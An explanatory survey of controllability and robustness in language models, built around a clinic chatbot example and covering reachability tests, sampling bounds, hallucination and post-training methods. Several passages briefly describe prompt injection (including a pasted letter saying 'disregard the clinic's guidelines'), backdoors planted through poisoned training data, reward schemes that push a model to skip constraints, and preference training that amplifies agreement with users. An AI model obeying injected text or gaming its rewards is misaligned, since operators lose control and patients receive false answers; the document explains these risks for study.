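# Controllability and robustness of language models as near-term research goals

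## What controllability and robustness mean for a language model

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text and usually trained further to follow instructions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, as do many tools for search, programming and customer support. Controllability is how reliably a person entitled to direct the model can get the output they ask for. Robustness is how well the model maintains its performance when its inputs differ from those its makers built or tested it on. Both are near-term goals because they concern systems that people already use.

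Suppose a clinic puts a language model on its website to answer patients' questions. The clinic gives the model its treatment guidelines and tells it to answer only from them and to keep every answer under 100 words. A new receptionist could mostly follow these instructions, but whether the model can depends on how it learned its behaviour.

### From next-word prediction to an assistant

Developers begin with pretraining, for which they collect a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, and split it into tokens (words or pieces of words). The network takes in a stretch of tokens and returns a probability for every token that could come next. In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) describe the aim as finding the weights (the network's adjustable numbers) that minimise the sum of −log P(next token | preceding tokens) over all the text. Each term in the sum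 is larger when the network gave a lower probability to the token that actually followed, so training adjusts the weights to give higher probability to what people tended to write next.

To produce text, a program draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the network again. It repeats these steps until it draws a token that marks the end of the text. A setting called temperature controls how often the program picks less likely tokens.

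A model at this stage resembles autocomplete. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) also makes this comparison. Given the clinic's two instructions, the model might well continue with a third, since lists often go on that way. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers show it examples of good answers, collect judgements about which of two answers is better, or reward answers that pass some check, and adjust the weights each time. In January 2026 Anthropic, which makes Claude, published a long document describing the character and conduct it wants from the model, which it calls a constitution. Claude uses that document to generate training material, including sample conversations and rankings of possible responses, and Anthropic can train later versions on this material.

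Prompting comes last and does not change the model's weights. A prompt is the text the model receives at the time of use, including the clinic's guidelines and instructions.

No one in this process writes a rule that the network must execute. The model receives the words "under 100 words" as more text to continue from, and post-training has made short answers more likely after text of that kind. The instruction therefore influences the length of the answer but doesn't guarantee it. Anthropic acknowledges in its constitution that its "training methods remain imperfect and imprecise". The clinic could have an ordinary program count the words and send back any answer that is too long, but there is no comparably simple check for "only from the guidelines".

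### Controllability

The definition refers to people *entitled* to direct the model, and the companies have had to specify who those people are. Anthropic lists itself, then "operators" (the businesses that build products on Claude), then users, and asks the model to trust each to a different degree. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a similar chain of command, from OpenAI through developers to users. In the example, the clinic is the operator and the patient is the user, while the writer of a letter that the patient pastes into the chat is neither.

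The qualification matters because anyone can steer a model. Soatto and colleagues argue that a chatbot is controllable in the mathematical sense, and that a skilled adversary could therefore steer it too. A model that any text can steer would be useless to the clinic.

"Can we control it?" runs together several questions. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, pull apart three assumptions that most attempts at control make silently:

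- Can the output be reached? There has to be some permitted input that gets a usable answer of under 100 words out of the model. The outputs that permitted inputs can produce from a given starting point form what control theorists call the reachable set.
- Can it be reached from any starting point? An instruction may work in a fresh chat and fail forty messages into a conversation about something else.
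- Does the output match the request? If the clinic changes its limit from 100 words to 50, the answers should shrink to fit.

Models that can produce the full range of outputs from nearly any opening can still differ in how closely they follow a request. Cheng and colleagues asked small models for stories at a given level of formality. Given five worked examples and several rounds of feedback, two of them, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, could cover the whole scale from nearly every opening, but Qwen's stories followed the requested level more closely.

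A yes to the first question can mean very little, because the model may reach the meaning with only a small probability. Soatto and colleagues distinguish such a meaning from one that the model reaches almost certainly. For example, an assistant that stays inside the guidelines only one time in a thousand is of no use to a clinic.

A response can also fail to match a request in more than one way. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) scores texts on several scales, including length and reading level, and distinguishes too much or too little of the requested change from side effects, which are changes the user didn't request. It reports side effects across model families, including in strong models. A medical assistant would produce a side effect if it shortened an answer as asked but also added jargon that the patient couldn't understand.

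### Robustness

The clinic will have tried its assistant on some set of questions before putting it online. Patients then ask other questions, in other words. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models*, define robustness as a model's ability to maintain "performance, consistency, and reliability" across a wide range of prompts, and give a formula for it. Lightly tidied, it asks for the weights θ that achieve

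min over θ of max over ε in Δ of [ L(M(X), Y) + α · L(M(X′), Y′) + β · d(L(M(X)), L(M(X′))) ]

X stands for the original inputs and Y for their right answers. X′ and Y′ are the altered inputs and their right answers. M is the model, L is a loss that grows as the answers get worse, and d is the distance between the results on the original and altered inputs. Δ is the set of allowed alterations, ε is one of them, and α and β set how much each part counts. Read from the inside out, the formula applies the allowed alteration that does the most damage, adds up that damage, and selects model weights that keep this worst-case total small.

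The two loss terms capture performance, and the distance term captures consistency. Zhang and colleagues use "reliability" only for cases where the alteration changes the right answer. The clinic badly needs reliability, because "What dose for my daughter, she is 14?" and "What dose for my daughter, she is 4?" differ by a single character but require different answers. An assistant that answered both alike would be consistent but wrong about at least one of them.

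The formula leaves open what to include in Δ, which is the hardest choice. A model may handle every spelling mistake and still fail under a deliberate attack, so calling it "robust" means little unless we specify the changes it is robust to. Zhang and colleagues sort these changes into two families. In the adversarial family, the input changes but the right answer stays the same. They include typing errors and very long inputs here alongside deliberate attacks, which stretches the word "adversarial" somewhat. One such attack is prompt injection, where someone plants text in material the model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction.

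The other family concerns distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained or tested on and the data it encounters in use. For example, the clinic's staff may have written all the test questions, in full sentences, while its patients write in slang or ask about an illness that appeared last month. The survey counts two outputs as correct under distribution shift, the right answer or "NotKnown". This standard seems sensible, though a model could meet it by replying "NotKnown" to everything unfamiliar, which would make it of little use to patients.

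*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2025) groups these demands under the term "reliable". It defines a reliable model as one that performs its intended functions accurately, consistently and robustly, especially under distribution shift.

### Hallucination, abstention and calibration

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states confidently. Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude an investment fund, and DeepSeek "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three gave wrong answers rather than replying "I don't know".

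Researchers commonly distinguish errors of factuality, which conflict with verifiable facts, from errors of faithfulness, which conflict with the supplied text or instructions. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) adopts this distinction from earlier work by Huang and colleagues. Both categories matter in the clinic example because an answer that is faithful to the guidelines can be false if they are out of date, and a true answer drawn from pretraining data can still break the instruction to use only the guidelines.

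What the clinic wants when the guidelines are silent is abstention: the assistant declines to answer, for example by saying "I don't know", and perhaps suggests a phone call. Good abstention depends on calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* explains it with weather forecasts: of all the days on which a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains on 30%. If the assistant's confidence is calibrated, the clinic can have it stay silent below, say, 95%. If it reports 95% and is right 70% of the time, the cut-off protects nobody. (Cheng and colleagues use "calibration" for the match between output and request, which is a separate matter.)

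A language model may not abstain from answering even when the prompt asks it to. *Why language models hallucinate*, a 2025 preprint, describes a prompt that asked an open-source model for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the researchers. The prompt told the model to answer only if it knew, and to give the day and month. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong. It followed the formatting instruction but not the condition, so each reply showed a failure of control as well as being false.

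### Three senses of data efficiency

Much of the argument about how to reach these goals depends on data efficiency, or how few examples it takes to teach, change or test a behaviour. The number differs for each of these tasks.

A model may not learn a fact from only a few examples. Kalai and colleagues show, in a simplified setting, that a pretrained model's hallucination rate on a class of facts is at least roughly the share of those facts that occur exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays occur once, the model should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. Capitals of countries occur many times, and models rarely get them wrong. A dosing rule specific to one clinic is much more like a birthday than a capital, which is a good reason to put the clinic's guidelines in the prompt.

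A small amount of training data can change a model's behaviour. In work from 2026, Anthropic trained Claude on a small set of chats in which the model advises a user about an ethical dilemma. Claude's rate of misconduct then fell to zero in a quite different test, where it faced such dilemmas itself while using software tools. Wang reports in *From Risks to Resilience* that an attacker can also plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that lets anyone who knows it control the model, by adding a very small number of malicious instructions to the training data.

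Cheng and colleagues prove a bound on how many samples are needed to observe, with high probability, every outcome of a given frequency. Suppose there are two outcomes, "under 100 words" and "too long", and the conversation always opens the same way. By their formula, 72 randomly drawn prompts are enough to reveal, with 95% confidence, any outcome that occurs at least 5% of the time. For an outcome that occurs 1% of the time, the number is 368. The guarantee holds only for prompts from the same source, so testing 368 tidy questions would not guarantee the clinic anything about the messier questions its patients ask.

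### How the clinic's assistant can fail

The first example is a failure of control. A patient asks how long to rest a sprained ankle, and the assistant gives the advice in the guidelines in 160 words, however the patient phrases the question. Its answer is accurate and stable, but it doesn't follow the clinic's instructions.

A model can be under control and still give false information. For example, if the guidelines contain last year's vaccine schedule, the assistant can repeat it faithfully in 80 words to everyone who asks. Wang lists outdated vaccine advice among the things a medical assistant might get wrong, along with suggesting prescription drugs without authorisation.

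Robustness is harder to isolate because it is a property of many answers taken together. Suppose the assistant gave short, correct, guideline-based answers to every question the staff tried. A patient then asks one of those questions with three spelling mistakes and gets 300 words of general advice. That answer, taken alone, is a failure of control. The robustness failure is that the spelling mistakes changed how the assistant answered. An assistant that always wrote 300 words of general advice would not have this robustness failure.

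In practice, one failure tends to lead to another. If the guidelines do not mention a drug and the assistant invents a dose, it states a falsehood and also breaks the instruction to use only the guidelines. Following an instruction can also make an answer false. If the assistant drops the clause "unless you are pregnant" to stay under 100 words, the answer becomes wrong for some of its readers. And if a pasted letter contains the line "disregard the clinic's guidelines" and the assistant complies, the clinic may lose control of the assistant and the patient may get a false answer as a result.

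### Where the two goals came from

Both goals grew out of research on text generation, when models had more basic problems. Models repeated themselves, copied from their context, and varied in quality with small changes in the prompt or sampling settings. *Beyond Maximum-Likelihood Training* (Arora, 2024) treated these as problems of robustness, and grouped toxic text, bias and hallucination under controllability and safety. It traced both kinds of problem to the pretraining objective, which treats writing as a series of separate one-token predictions and doesn't account for what users prefer.

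The first of these weaknesses leads the model to create its own distribution shift. The network is trained only to continue text that people wrote, but in use it continues its own. An early error therefore gives it an input slightly unlike anything it learned from, which makes another error more likely. Arora and his co-workers measured the accumulated error and found that it grows roughly with the square of the text's length. To address the second weakness, they built Director, a model with an added classifier that estimates at every token whether the text is heading towards something unwanted, such as a repetition or an insult.

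In *Towards Controllable and Data-Efficient Natural Language Generation*, Du (2024) combined control with the problem of adapting a model to a specialised field using little data. Wang's research statement from late 2024 treated robustness and controllability as a single programme.

A more mathematical line of work began in 2023, when Soatto and colleagues took up the question after users had talked a popular chatbot into spooky or outrageous replies and public access to it had been cut back. A few months later, *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) introduced the reachable set as the central object and proved a limit on what a prompt can do to self-attention, the component through which the tokens in a model's input affect one another.

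Researchers agree fairly well on what they want from language models, but much less on what stands in the way. Some think the main obstacle is that nobody has checked which outputs a given model can be made to produce, so controllability must be measured first. Others blame current training methods for instilling the intended behaviour only imperfectly, and expect better training to deliver both controllability and robustness. Researchers who want to control models without retraining them consider retraining itself the obstacle, because it is too slow and too imprecise for needs that change from one deployment to the next. A fourth view is that models hallucinate because scoring rewards guessing over admitting ignorance. A fifth is that errors will always remain, and that models lack a reliable way to tell which of their answers to withhold. The most pessimistic view is that the obstacle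 is next-word prediction, and that no amount of training or prompting will make a system based on it controllable.

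## The view that controllability must be measured first

Control theory, a branch of engineering, studies how to choose inputs that bring a system to a desired state. Engineers usually check whether such inputs exist before looking for them. Cheng and colleagues, mostly at Apple, argue that research on language models has skipped this step. People try to control models by rewording prompts, further training, or activation steering, which alters the network's internal values as it runs. They assume that their chosen method can produce the desired output, however the conversation began.

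If a model can't be made to behave as required, refining the method of instruction won't help. Suppose that when a conversation opens in certain ways, no wording of the instruction gets a clinic's assistant to answer in under 100 words. Testing the model at the start would show the clinic that it needs a different one, and could save it weeks of rewording the instruction.

Cheng and colleagues therefore study only what the available inputs could achieve, and they offer definitions, a sampling procedure and free software for finding this out. They set aside the design of a controller, which is a rule that picks the right input for each desired result.

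### A conversation as a control process

They model a conversation as a *dialogue process* with six parts, written (φ, T, X, U, h, Y). T counts the turns and X is the set of possible texts. U is the set of inputs that the person steering the model may use, which for prompting means the messages they may send. The model itself is φ. The readout h is a program that scores each reply, and Y is the set of possible scores. From an opening text x₀, the conversation runs as follows:

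x_t = φ(x_{t−1}, …, x₀; u_{t−1}, …, u₀)  and  y_t = h(x_t)

Each reply depends on all the earlier texts and inputs, and the readout h turns that reply into a score. For the clinic's length limit, h would count words.

In this notation, the reachable set from one opening is

R(x₀, U, t) = { y in Y : some u₀, …, u_{t−1} in U give y_t = y }

The controllable set contains only the scores that are reachable from every opening, so it is the overlap of all the reachable sets:

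C_t = ⋂ R(x₀, U, t), taken over all openings x₀

This is a very strict standard, since a single strange opening can remove a score from the set. Cheng and colleagues relax it with a tolerance α. Writing μ(y) for the share of openings from which y is reachable, they define the α-controllable set as

C_t^α = { y : μ(y) ≥ 1 − α }

With α = 0.1, a score belongs to the set if at least 90% of openings can reach it. In the paper's small example, there are four openings (a blank start, "Hi", "Hello" and "Hey"), and the user asks for sentences of different lengths. Three of the four openings can reach each of the lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8, though the three may differ between lengths. The strict controllable set therefore contains none of these lengths, while the set for α = 0.25 contains all of them.

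Two approximations make the sets measurable. A model builds its replies from a finite vocabulary, so it may be unable to score exactly 0.333 on formality even if it can come very close. Cheng and colleagues therefore divide a continuous scale into bins and test whether the model can produce replies in each bin. They also ignore any bin that randomly chosen inputs reach with a probability below a threshold p.

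A model that ignored every instruction and picked a level of formality at random would count as fully controllable, because it could produce every level from any opening. Cheng and colleagues therefore measure separately whether the output matches the request.

(The word "controllability" has other uses in this literature. Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model*, use it for how strongly each token shapes the later internal state of Mamba, a family of models built without self-attention. Their score can show which words matter to the model, but not whether an operator will get the output they asked for.)

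### How many conversations are enough

Nobody can try every input from every opening, so the procedure samples. For one opening, it runs m conversations with randomly drawn inputs and records which bins the replies land in. With N bins and an accepted failure probability δ_R, the number of conversations must satisfy

m ≥ max( N, log(δ_R / N) / log(1 − p) )

The proof starts with a single bin of probability p or more. A random conversation misses it with probability at most 1 − p, so m independent conversations all miss it with probability at most (1 − p)^m. There are at most N such bins, so the probability of missing at least one is at most N(1 − p)^m. Setting this equal to δ_R and solving for m gives the second term. The first term is there because m conversations can land in at most m bins.

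The procedure then repeats this for k randomly drawn openings and keeps only the bins that turned up for all of them. The number of openings must satisfy

k ≥ log(ε · δ_C) / log(1 − α)

Fewer than a share 1 − α of openings can reach a bin outside the α-controllable set, so such a bin is still kept after k openings with probability below (1 − α)^k. The tester tolerates an amount ε of wrongly kept material, with each bin weighted by the share of openings that reach it, and accepts a probability δ_C of exceeding that amount. The overall confidence is at least (1 − δ_C)(1 − δ_R)^k.

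Suppose the clinic wants to adjust how formal its assistant sounds. It divides the formality scale into 10 bins and sets p = 0.05 and δ_R = 0.001. The first formula gives log(0.0001) / log(0.95), which rounds up to 180 conversations for each opening. With α = 0.1 and ε = δ_C = 0.05, the second gives log(0.0025) / log(0.9), which rounds up to 57 openings. The clinic has to run 180 × 57 = 10,260 conversations, and its overall confidence is 0.95 × 0.999^57, or about 0.90.

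The failure probability for each reachable set is one in a thousand, stricter than the 5% allowed elsewhere, because the result depends on all 57 sets being right at once. This is the exponent k in the overall confidence. If the clinic accepted a 5% failure probability for each set, it would need only 104 conversations per opening, but its overall confidence would fall to 0.95 × 0.95^57, which is about 5%. Lowering δ_R takes relatively few extra conversations because m grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ_R. Going from 104 to 180 conversations per opening raises the overall confidence from 5% to 90%, and reaching 95% takes roughly 12,400 conversations in total.

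Cheng and colleagues checked the first bound on Gemma3-4B, a small model from Google. They scored 10,000 of its replies to approximate the truth, then ran the sampling procedure 200 times. The recommended 104 samples met the 95% target, and about 40 would have been enough, so the bound was safe and not very wasteful in this case.

The required number of samples, m, rises quickly for rare outcomes because it is roughly proportional to 1/p. One of their worked examples asks whether prompting can keep a model's toxicity score between 0 and 0.4, with 8 bins, p = 0.001 and a 5% failure probability. They report that this takes 2,204 samples, but their formula gives 5,073. The discrepancy seems to come from mixing base-10 and natural logarithms.

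A more serious problem is that the second bound limits only false positives, the bins that the procedure wrongly keeps. Cheng and colleagues add that the procedure cannot wrongly discard a bin, but this appears to hold only for bins that every opening can reach. A bin that 95% of openings can reach belongs in the α-controllable set when α = 0.1. The chance that all 57 sampled openings can reach it is 0.95^57, again about 5%, so the procedure will usually discard it. A finding of full controllability is therefore much stronger evidence than a finding that a model falls short, which may mean only that one or two of the 57 openings failed to reach a bin.

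### What the tests found

In the main experiment, on the formality of stories, Cheng and colleagues had another model, Mistral-7B, write the conversation openings. They sent the request to SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B or Gemma3-4B (the number before the B is the size in billions of weights) and used a trained classifier to score the reply from 0 to 1. If the score was off, they sent the model an automatic message with the requested level, the level it had produced, whether that was too formal or too informal, and a request to try again. Conversations ran for up to five turns.

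Without examples in the prompt, none of the three models covered the whole scale by the fifth turn, and all leaned towards formal text. Qwen and Gemma reached full coverage only with five examples, and SmolLM fell short even then. Qwen and Gemma did better with five examples and a single turn than with five turns of feedback and no examples, while SmolLM did better with the feedback.

After feedback such as "you gave 12, I asked for 26", the models often overshot the target, though a person would probably edge upwards. This was most visible in the runs with five examples. In one successful published conversation, Qwen was asked for 25.65% formality and wrote "wow i'm so tired of this weather" (12.27%), then "i'm really fed up with the rain today" (25.24%). When the request was for 96.31%, Qwen's first four replies all scored between 99.6% and 99.8%. The second, third and fourth were variations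 on "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once", and the fifth repeated the second word for word.

Cheng and colleagues ran Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion weights on the formality task without examples. The controllable share of the scale kept growing up to the largest model, but the match between request and output improved mostly among the smallest models and then levelled off. The 14-billion model still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average. Two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1 differ by 0.33 on average, so output of random formality would have done only slightly worse. Qwen3-4B had a median error of 0.09 when its prompt contained five examples, so on this task examples seem to have helped more than ten billion extra weights.

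The other tasks were to give an even or an odd number, write a string of 1 to 10 characters, or write a sentence with a given average word length. Most people would find these easier than controlling formality. The table shows how much of each scale Cheng and colleagues found controllable with five examples in the prompt.

| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality, 0 to 1 | not all | all | all |
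| Even or odd number | not all | all | not all |
| String of 1 to 10 characters | under 80% | under 80% | 80% |
| Average word length, 2 to 10 letters | 18% | 7% | 61% |

The results don't follow any obvious order of difficulty. Gemma could cover the whole range of formality but failed the test on even and odd numbers, which has only two bins. Qwen was perfect on even and odd numbers but almost uncontrollable on word length, where it tended to fall back on stock sentences such as "A cat sat on a mat". A model's result on one of these tasks would be hard to predict from its result on another, which is the best support in the experiments for testing each use separately.

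Some of the failures look milder beside the accuracy figures. SmolLM usually gave an even or odd number as asked, yet it failed the controllability test on that task. A few bad openings would be enough to cause this. Whether it matters depends on the use. A clinic might accept an assistant that goes wrong after one opening in fifty, but an operator with a legal duty might not.

Cheng and colleagues also tested image generators and found the opposite combination in two of them. Both could produce the entire range of colour saturation, but the saturation they produced was barely related to the saturation requested, with a correlation below 0.1.

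### Earlier results on prompting

Soatto and colleagues had reached a more confident conclusion in 2023, largely by deduction. They define a meaning as a class of sentences that a trained function treats as equivalent. They count a model as controllable only if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting input will almost certainly lead the model to that sentence in a limited number of steps.

They then prove a necessary and a sufficient condition for a user to control the last few tokens of a conversation in which the user and a model take turns. The necessary condition is that changing the earlier tokens can produce any next output, whatever the most recent tokens are. The sufficient condition is much more demanding. With every other token held fixed, each choice of one particular token must lead to a different output, and every output must result from some choice.

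The theorems don't establish that real models meet the second condition, so Soatto and colleagues rely on a postulate that a well-trained model effectively pairs meanings one to one, which would let someone find a prompt for any meaning they want. Their experiments concern how a network represents meaning and did not test whether prompts can steer a chatbot. Cheng and colleagues object that theory of this kind often rests on impractical assumptions. Their own results partly support this objection, since most of the small models they tested could not cover even a simple scale from nearly every opening.

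Soatto and colleagues also draw a practical conclusion that holds even if one doubts the postulate. If inputs can push a model towards unwanted meanings, its designer can build safeguards into the step that chooses each token to steer the text away before it reaches them, much as a robot's route planner avoids obstacles.

A few months later, Bhargava, Witkowski and their co-authors tested reachability directly in *What's the Magic Word?*. They took fragments of Wikipedia text, 8 to 32 tokens long, and searched for short prompts that, placed before a fragment, would make a chosen token the model's most likely next token. They call a model k-ε controllable on a set of such cases if prompts of at most k tokens can reach the target in all but at most a fraction ε of them.

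With prompts of up to 10 tokens, the search could force the actual next token in at least 97% of 5,000 cases on all three models tested (Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b). It could force any of the 75 most likely tokens at least 85% of the time. When the researchers drew targets evenly from the whole ranking, the success rate for Falcon-7b fell to 46%. Even so, a prompt of four tokens or fewer sometimes made one of the least likely tokens the most likely. A token's initial probability therefore did not reliably predict whether a prompt could force it.

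These percentages are lower limits, because a failed search does not prove that no prompt exists. The same researchers' theorem about self-attention approaches the question from the other side. Suppose the fixed text alone would produce an output with a component Y⊥ at right angles to the desired one. A prompt of n tokens cannot bring about the desired output if, at any position in the fixed text,

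‖Y⊥‖ > n · γ

where γ depends on the layer's weights, the fixed text and the largest size that a prompt token's internal representation may have. The limit rises in proportion to n, so longer prompts rule out fewer outputs. The theorem covers one layer, however, and a language model stacks many of them with other components in between.

Differences in inputs and targets can explain why ten tokens could force almost any likely word in these experiments, while small models could not hold a requested formality in those of Cheng and colleagues. Bhargava and his co-authors used search algorithms that can exploit the network's internal gradients, and the resulting prompts did not have to make sense. Cheng and colleagues sent ordinary requests in plain English. Forcing one token is also a much smaller task than setting the tone of a whole reply. So far, the evidence suggests that an optimiser with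 access to the weights has far more control over a model than someone typing instructions.

Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026) survey this work in *When control meets large language models*. They describe prompting as open-loop control, in which the operator does not correct the input in response to the output. In their view, the available methods generally steer models without guaranteeing the result. Their open problems include how to control a model that writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers, and how to shape the whole distribution of its outputs instead of one reply. Cheng and colleagues closed the loop by feeding each score back to the model. Engineers normally use feedback to make a system settle on its target, but the overshooting suggests that a loop closed in plain language may not do so.

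### How far the guarantees reach

A guarantee from the sampling procedure applies to one combination of model, inputs, scorer and openings. Cheng and colleagues say that it doesn't carry over if any of these changes, and that whoever runs the test is responsible for choosing them well. Their own openings had nothing to do with formality. They note that this avoided a known difficulty, since other researchers have found that models take longer to steer when the earlier conversation conflicts with the request. A clinic's patients could create that conflict by opening with three paragraphs of slang when the clinic wants answers in formal English.

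The choice of scorer matters just as much. All of Qwen's replies to the 96.31% request scored as highly formal. But the prompt had asked for a story, and "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once" is barely a story. The test could not detect this failure because it measured only formality.

Scoring several qualities at once would help, but it would take many more conversations. Three unrelated qualities with 10 bins each give 1,000 combinations, and p can be no higher than 0.001 if the test is to cover them all. By the formulas above, with the other settings from the clinic's example unchanged, each opening would then need 13,809 conversations and the whole test about 787,000. Cheng and colleagues expect the real number to be lower, because qualities of text tend to vary together. Where it isn't, they suggest using coarse categories such as "safe" and "unsafe". *Controllable AI*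 (2026) uses the same sampling approach and names the joint certification of several correlated features as the natural next step.

*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* gives evidence that this step matters. Chang and colleagues asked models to rewrite texts along four scales (reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length) and measured the distance between the requested point and the result. The median error was 0.452 for Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model tested, compared with 0.770 for a baseline that picked levels at random. Side effects were typically 72% as large as the whole change, and a test of formality alone would have missed most of them.

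Cheng and colleagues have been criticized for testing only small models. Their largest had 14 billion weights, and the assistants most people were using by 2026 were far more capable. Their results across model sizes suggest that such models would cover more of each scale. Chang and colleagues partly address the criticism by testing larger models. They found that going from 8 to 70 billion weights made models better at judging *how much* to change, but side effects stayed common. Those models are also old by now, so neither study shows how a leading model of late 2026 would do. Anyone who can send enough messages to a current assistant could run the sampling procedure, because it doesn't require access to the model's weights.

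Measurement may not be able to come first, because someone has to choose a method of control before running the test. Qwen3-4B failed the formality test without examples but passed after only a few lines of examples were added to the prompt. A failure may therefore reflect a poor choice of method more than a limit of the model. The recommendation makes most sense as a check on each combination of model and method before anyone relies on it, which is still stricter than trying an instruction a few times to see whether it works.

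Passing the test also leaves the operator with the job of finding the right input. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, measured how hard that can be. They split the shortfall between the best conceivable output and the one a user actually gets into two parts:

shortfall = (best conceivable − best the model can produce) + (best the model can produce − what the user gets)

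To isolate the second part, they had each model generate a target and then asked people to get the same model to produce it again, so the target was certain to be something the model could produce. In the test of language models, 62 people tried to recreate 118 rewritten headlines with five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each person had five attempts and could not use words from the target, which made the task harder than most real ones. Raters were very satisfied with the results only 17% of the time, and the last attempt was closer to the target than the first only about half the time, no better than chance.

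A larger experiment with image generators may help explain why practice helped so little. People's best attempts were better than their first, but a language model achieved 52% of the same improvement by rewriting their first prompts the same number of times, without seeing the target or any of the images. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from having several tries rather than from learning to steer.

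## The view that better training will deliver both

In the headline test, people had to adapt to the model, but OpenAI, Anthropic and the other large laboratories mostly train the model until an ordinary request is enough. They treat missed instructions and invented facts as errors the model hasn't yet learned to avoid, and they expect more capable models and better post-training to fix them.

There is a good case that better training will deliver both controllability and robustness. Post-training has already turned text predictors into usable assistants without changing the network's design. An improvement to the model also reaches everyone who uses it, whereas a better prompt found by one clinic helps only that clinic.

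Capability matters too, because instructions don't cover every situation. A clinic that asks for answers "only from the guidelines" hasn't said what to do when a patient mentions chest pain and the guidelines cover only sprains. OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it wants models to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address", but prompting can't produce that judgment in a model too weak to understand the situation.

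### Learning from examples

Post-training usually starts with supervised instruction tuning. Developers collect requests, pair each one with a good answer, and train the network to predict that answer token by token. The loss is the same as in pretraining, but usually computed only on the answer. It measures how well the network predicts the example and has no separate penalty for breaking an instruction, so a model can predict nearly every token well and still tend to run a few words over a length limit.

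### Learning from preferences

Most people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a perfect one. Developers therefore have the model answer the same request twice and ask a person, or another model, to choose. From many such choices they train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score r such that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 2 points more than B, the formula predicts that raters will choose A about 88% of the time. Developers then adjust the language model to maximise the average of

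r(answer) − β · log( P_new(answer) / P_old(answer) )

The second term penalises drift from the model as it was before this stage, and β sets the size of the penalty. Without it, training tends to produce strange texts that the reward model overrates. Many developers now use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has the same goal but needs no separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

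This method can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. At the optimum, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β). Suppose raters shown two equally good answers pick, 60% of the time, the one that agrees with them. The difference in reward is then log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With β = 0.1, the odds of agreeing rise by a factor of about 58, so a model that used to agree half the time would agree 98% of the time. Real training may stop well short of the optimum, but it moves the model in this direction.

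### Rewards that a program can check

For some requests, a program can check the answer instead of a rater, for example by counting words or looking for a phone number. In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, the model writes several answers to a request and a program scores each one. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

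Suppose the clinic wants every answer to be under 100 words, include its phone number, and quote one sentence exactly from the guidelines. Early in training, the model writes four answers. The table compares a reward of 1 for meeting all three constraints with a reward of one third for each one met.

| Answer | Constraints it meets | All-or-nothing reward | Partial credit | Partial credit minus average |
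|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | length, phone number | 0 | 0.67 | +0.33 |
| 2 | length | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 3 | quotation | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 4 | none | 0 | 0 | −0.33 |

The all-or-nothing reward gives these answers the same score, so the model learns nothing from them. This would happen often. If the model meets the three constraints 50%, 20% and 10% of the time, independently, only one answer in a hundred meets all three, and 92% of groups of eight answers contain no success. With partial credit, the model can start learning straight away.

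Later in training, partial credit can reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose the model can reliably write a short answer with the phone number and no quotation, which scores 0.67. If it attempts all three constraints, it succeeds 40% of the time and scores 1. The other 60% of the time it quotes correctly but runs too long and leaves out the phone number, which scores 0.33. Attempting all three therefore averages 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.33 = 0.6, so training pushes the model towards never quoting the guidelines. Under the all-or-nothing reward, skipping the quotation scores 0 and attempting all three averages 0.4, so the model learns to attempt them. An equal mixture of the two rewards also favours attempting all three, which averages 0.5 against 0.33 for skipping the quotation, and it still gives the model something to learn from early in training.

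The program would give a perfect score to some bad answers, such as a reply that quotes a sentence about vaccines to someone with a sprained ankle. Cheng and colleagues found that small models did poorly on several tasks that are easy to reward with a program, such as those involving even numbers and strings of a set length, so those weaknesses may be among the easier ones to train away. But developers still have to rely on someone's judgement to assess whether a reply draws "only from the guidelines".

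### Written specifications

Whoever judges the answers needs a standard, and OpenAI and Anthropic both publish one. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Honesty includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain of, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A new subsection covers how the model should use earlier conversations and other context to understand what a person wants. OpenAI kept the chain of command for conflicting instructions but dropped much of the detailed guidance on style.

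Anthropic had made a similar move in January, when its new constitution for Claude replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, though it kept firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. Anthropic favors explanations partly because it thinks a model trained on a narrow rule may learn something broader than its developers intended. For example, it says that if Claude were trained to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns emotional, even when this doesn't serve the person, Claude might learn that covering itself matters more than the person's needs.

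Both companies hope that a model trained on reasons will behave well in cases nobody listed. An experiment by Anthropic gives some support for this, because Claude behaved better in a quite different test after Anthropic trained it on chats about ethical dilemmas.

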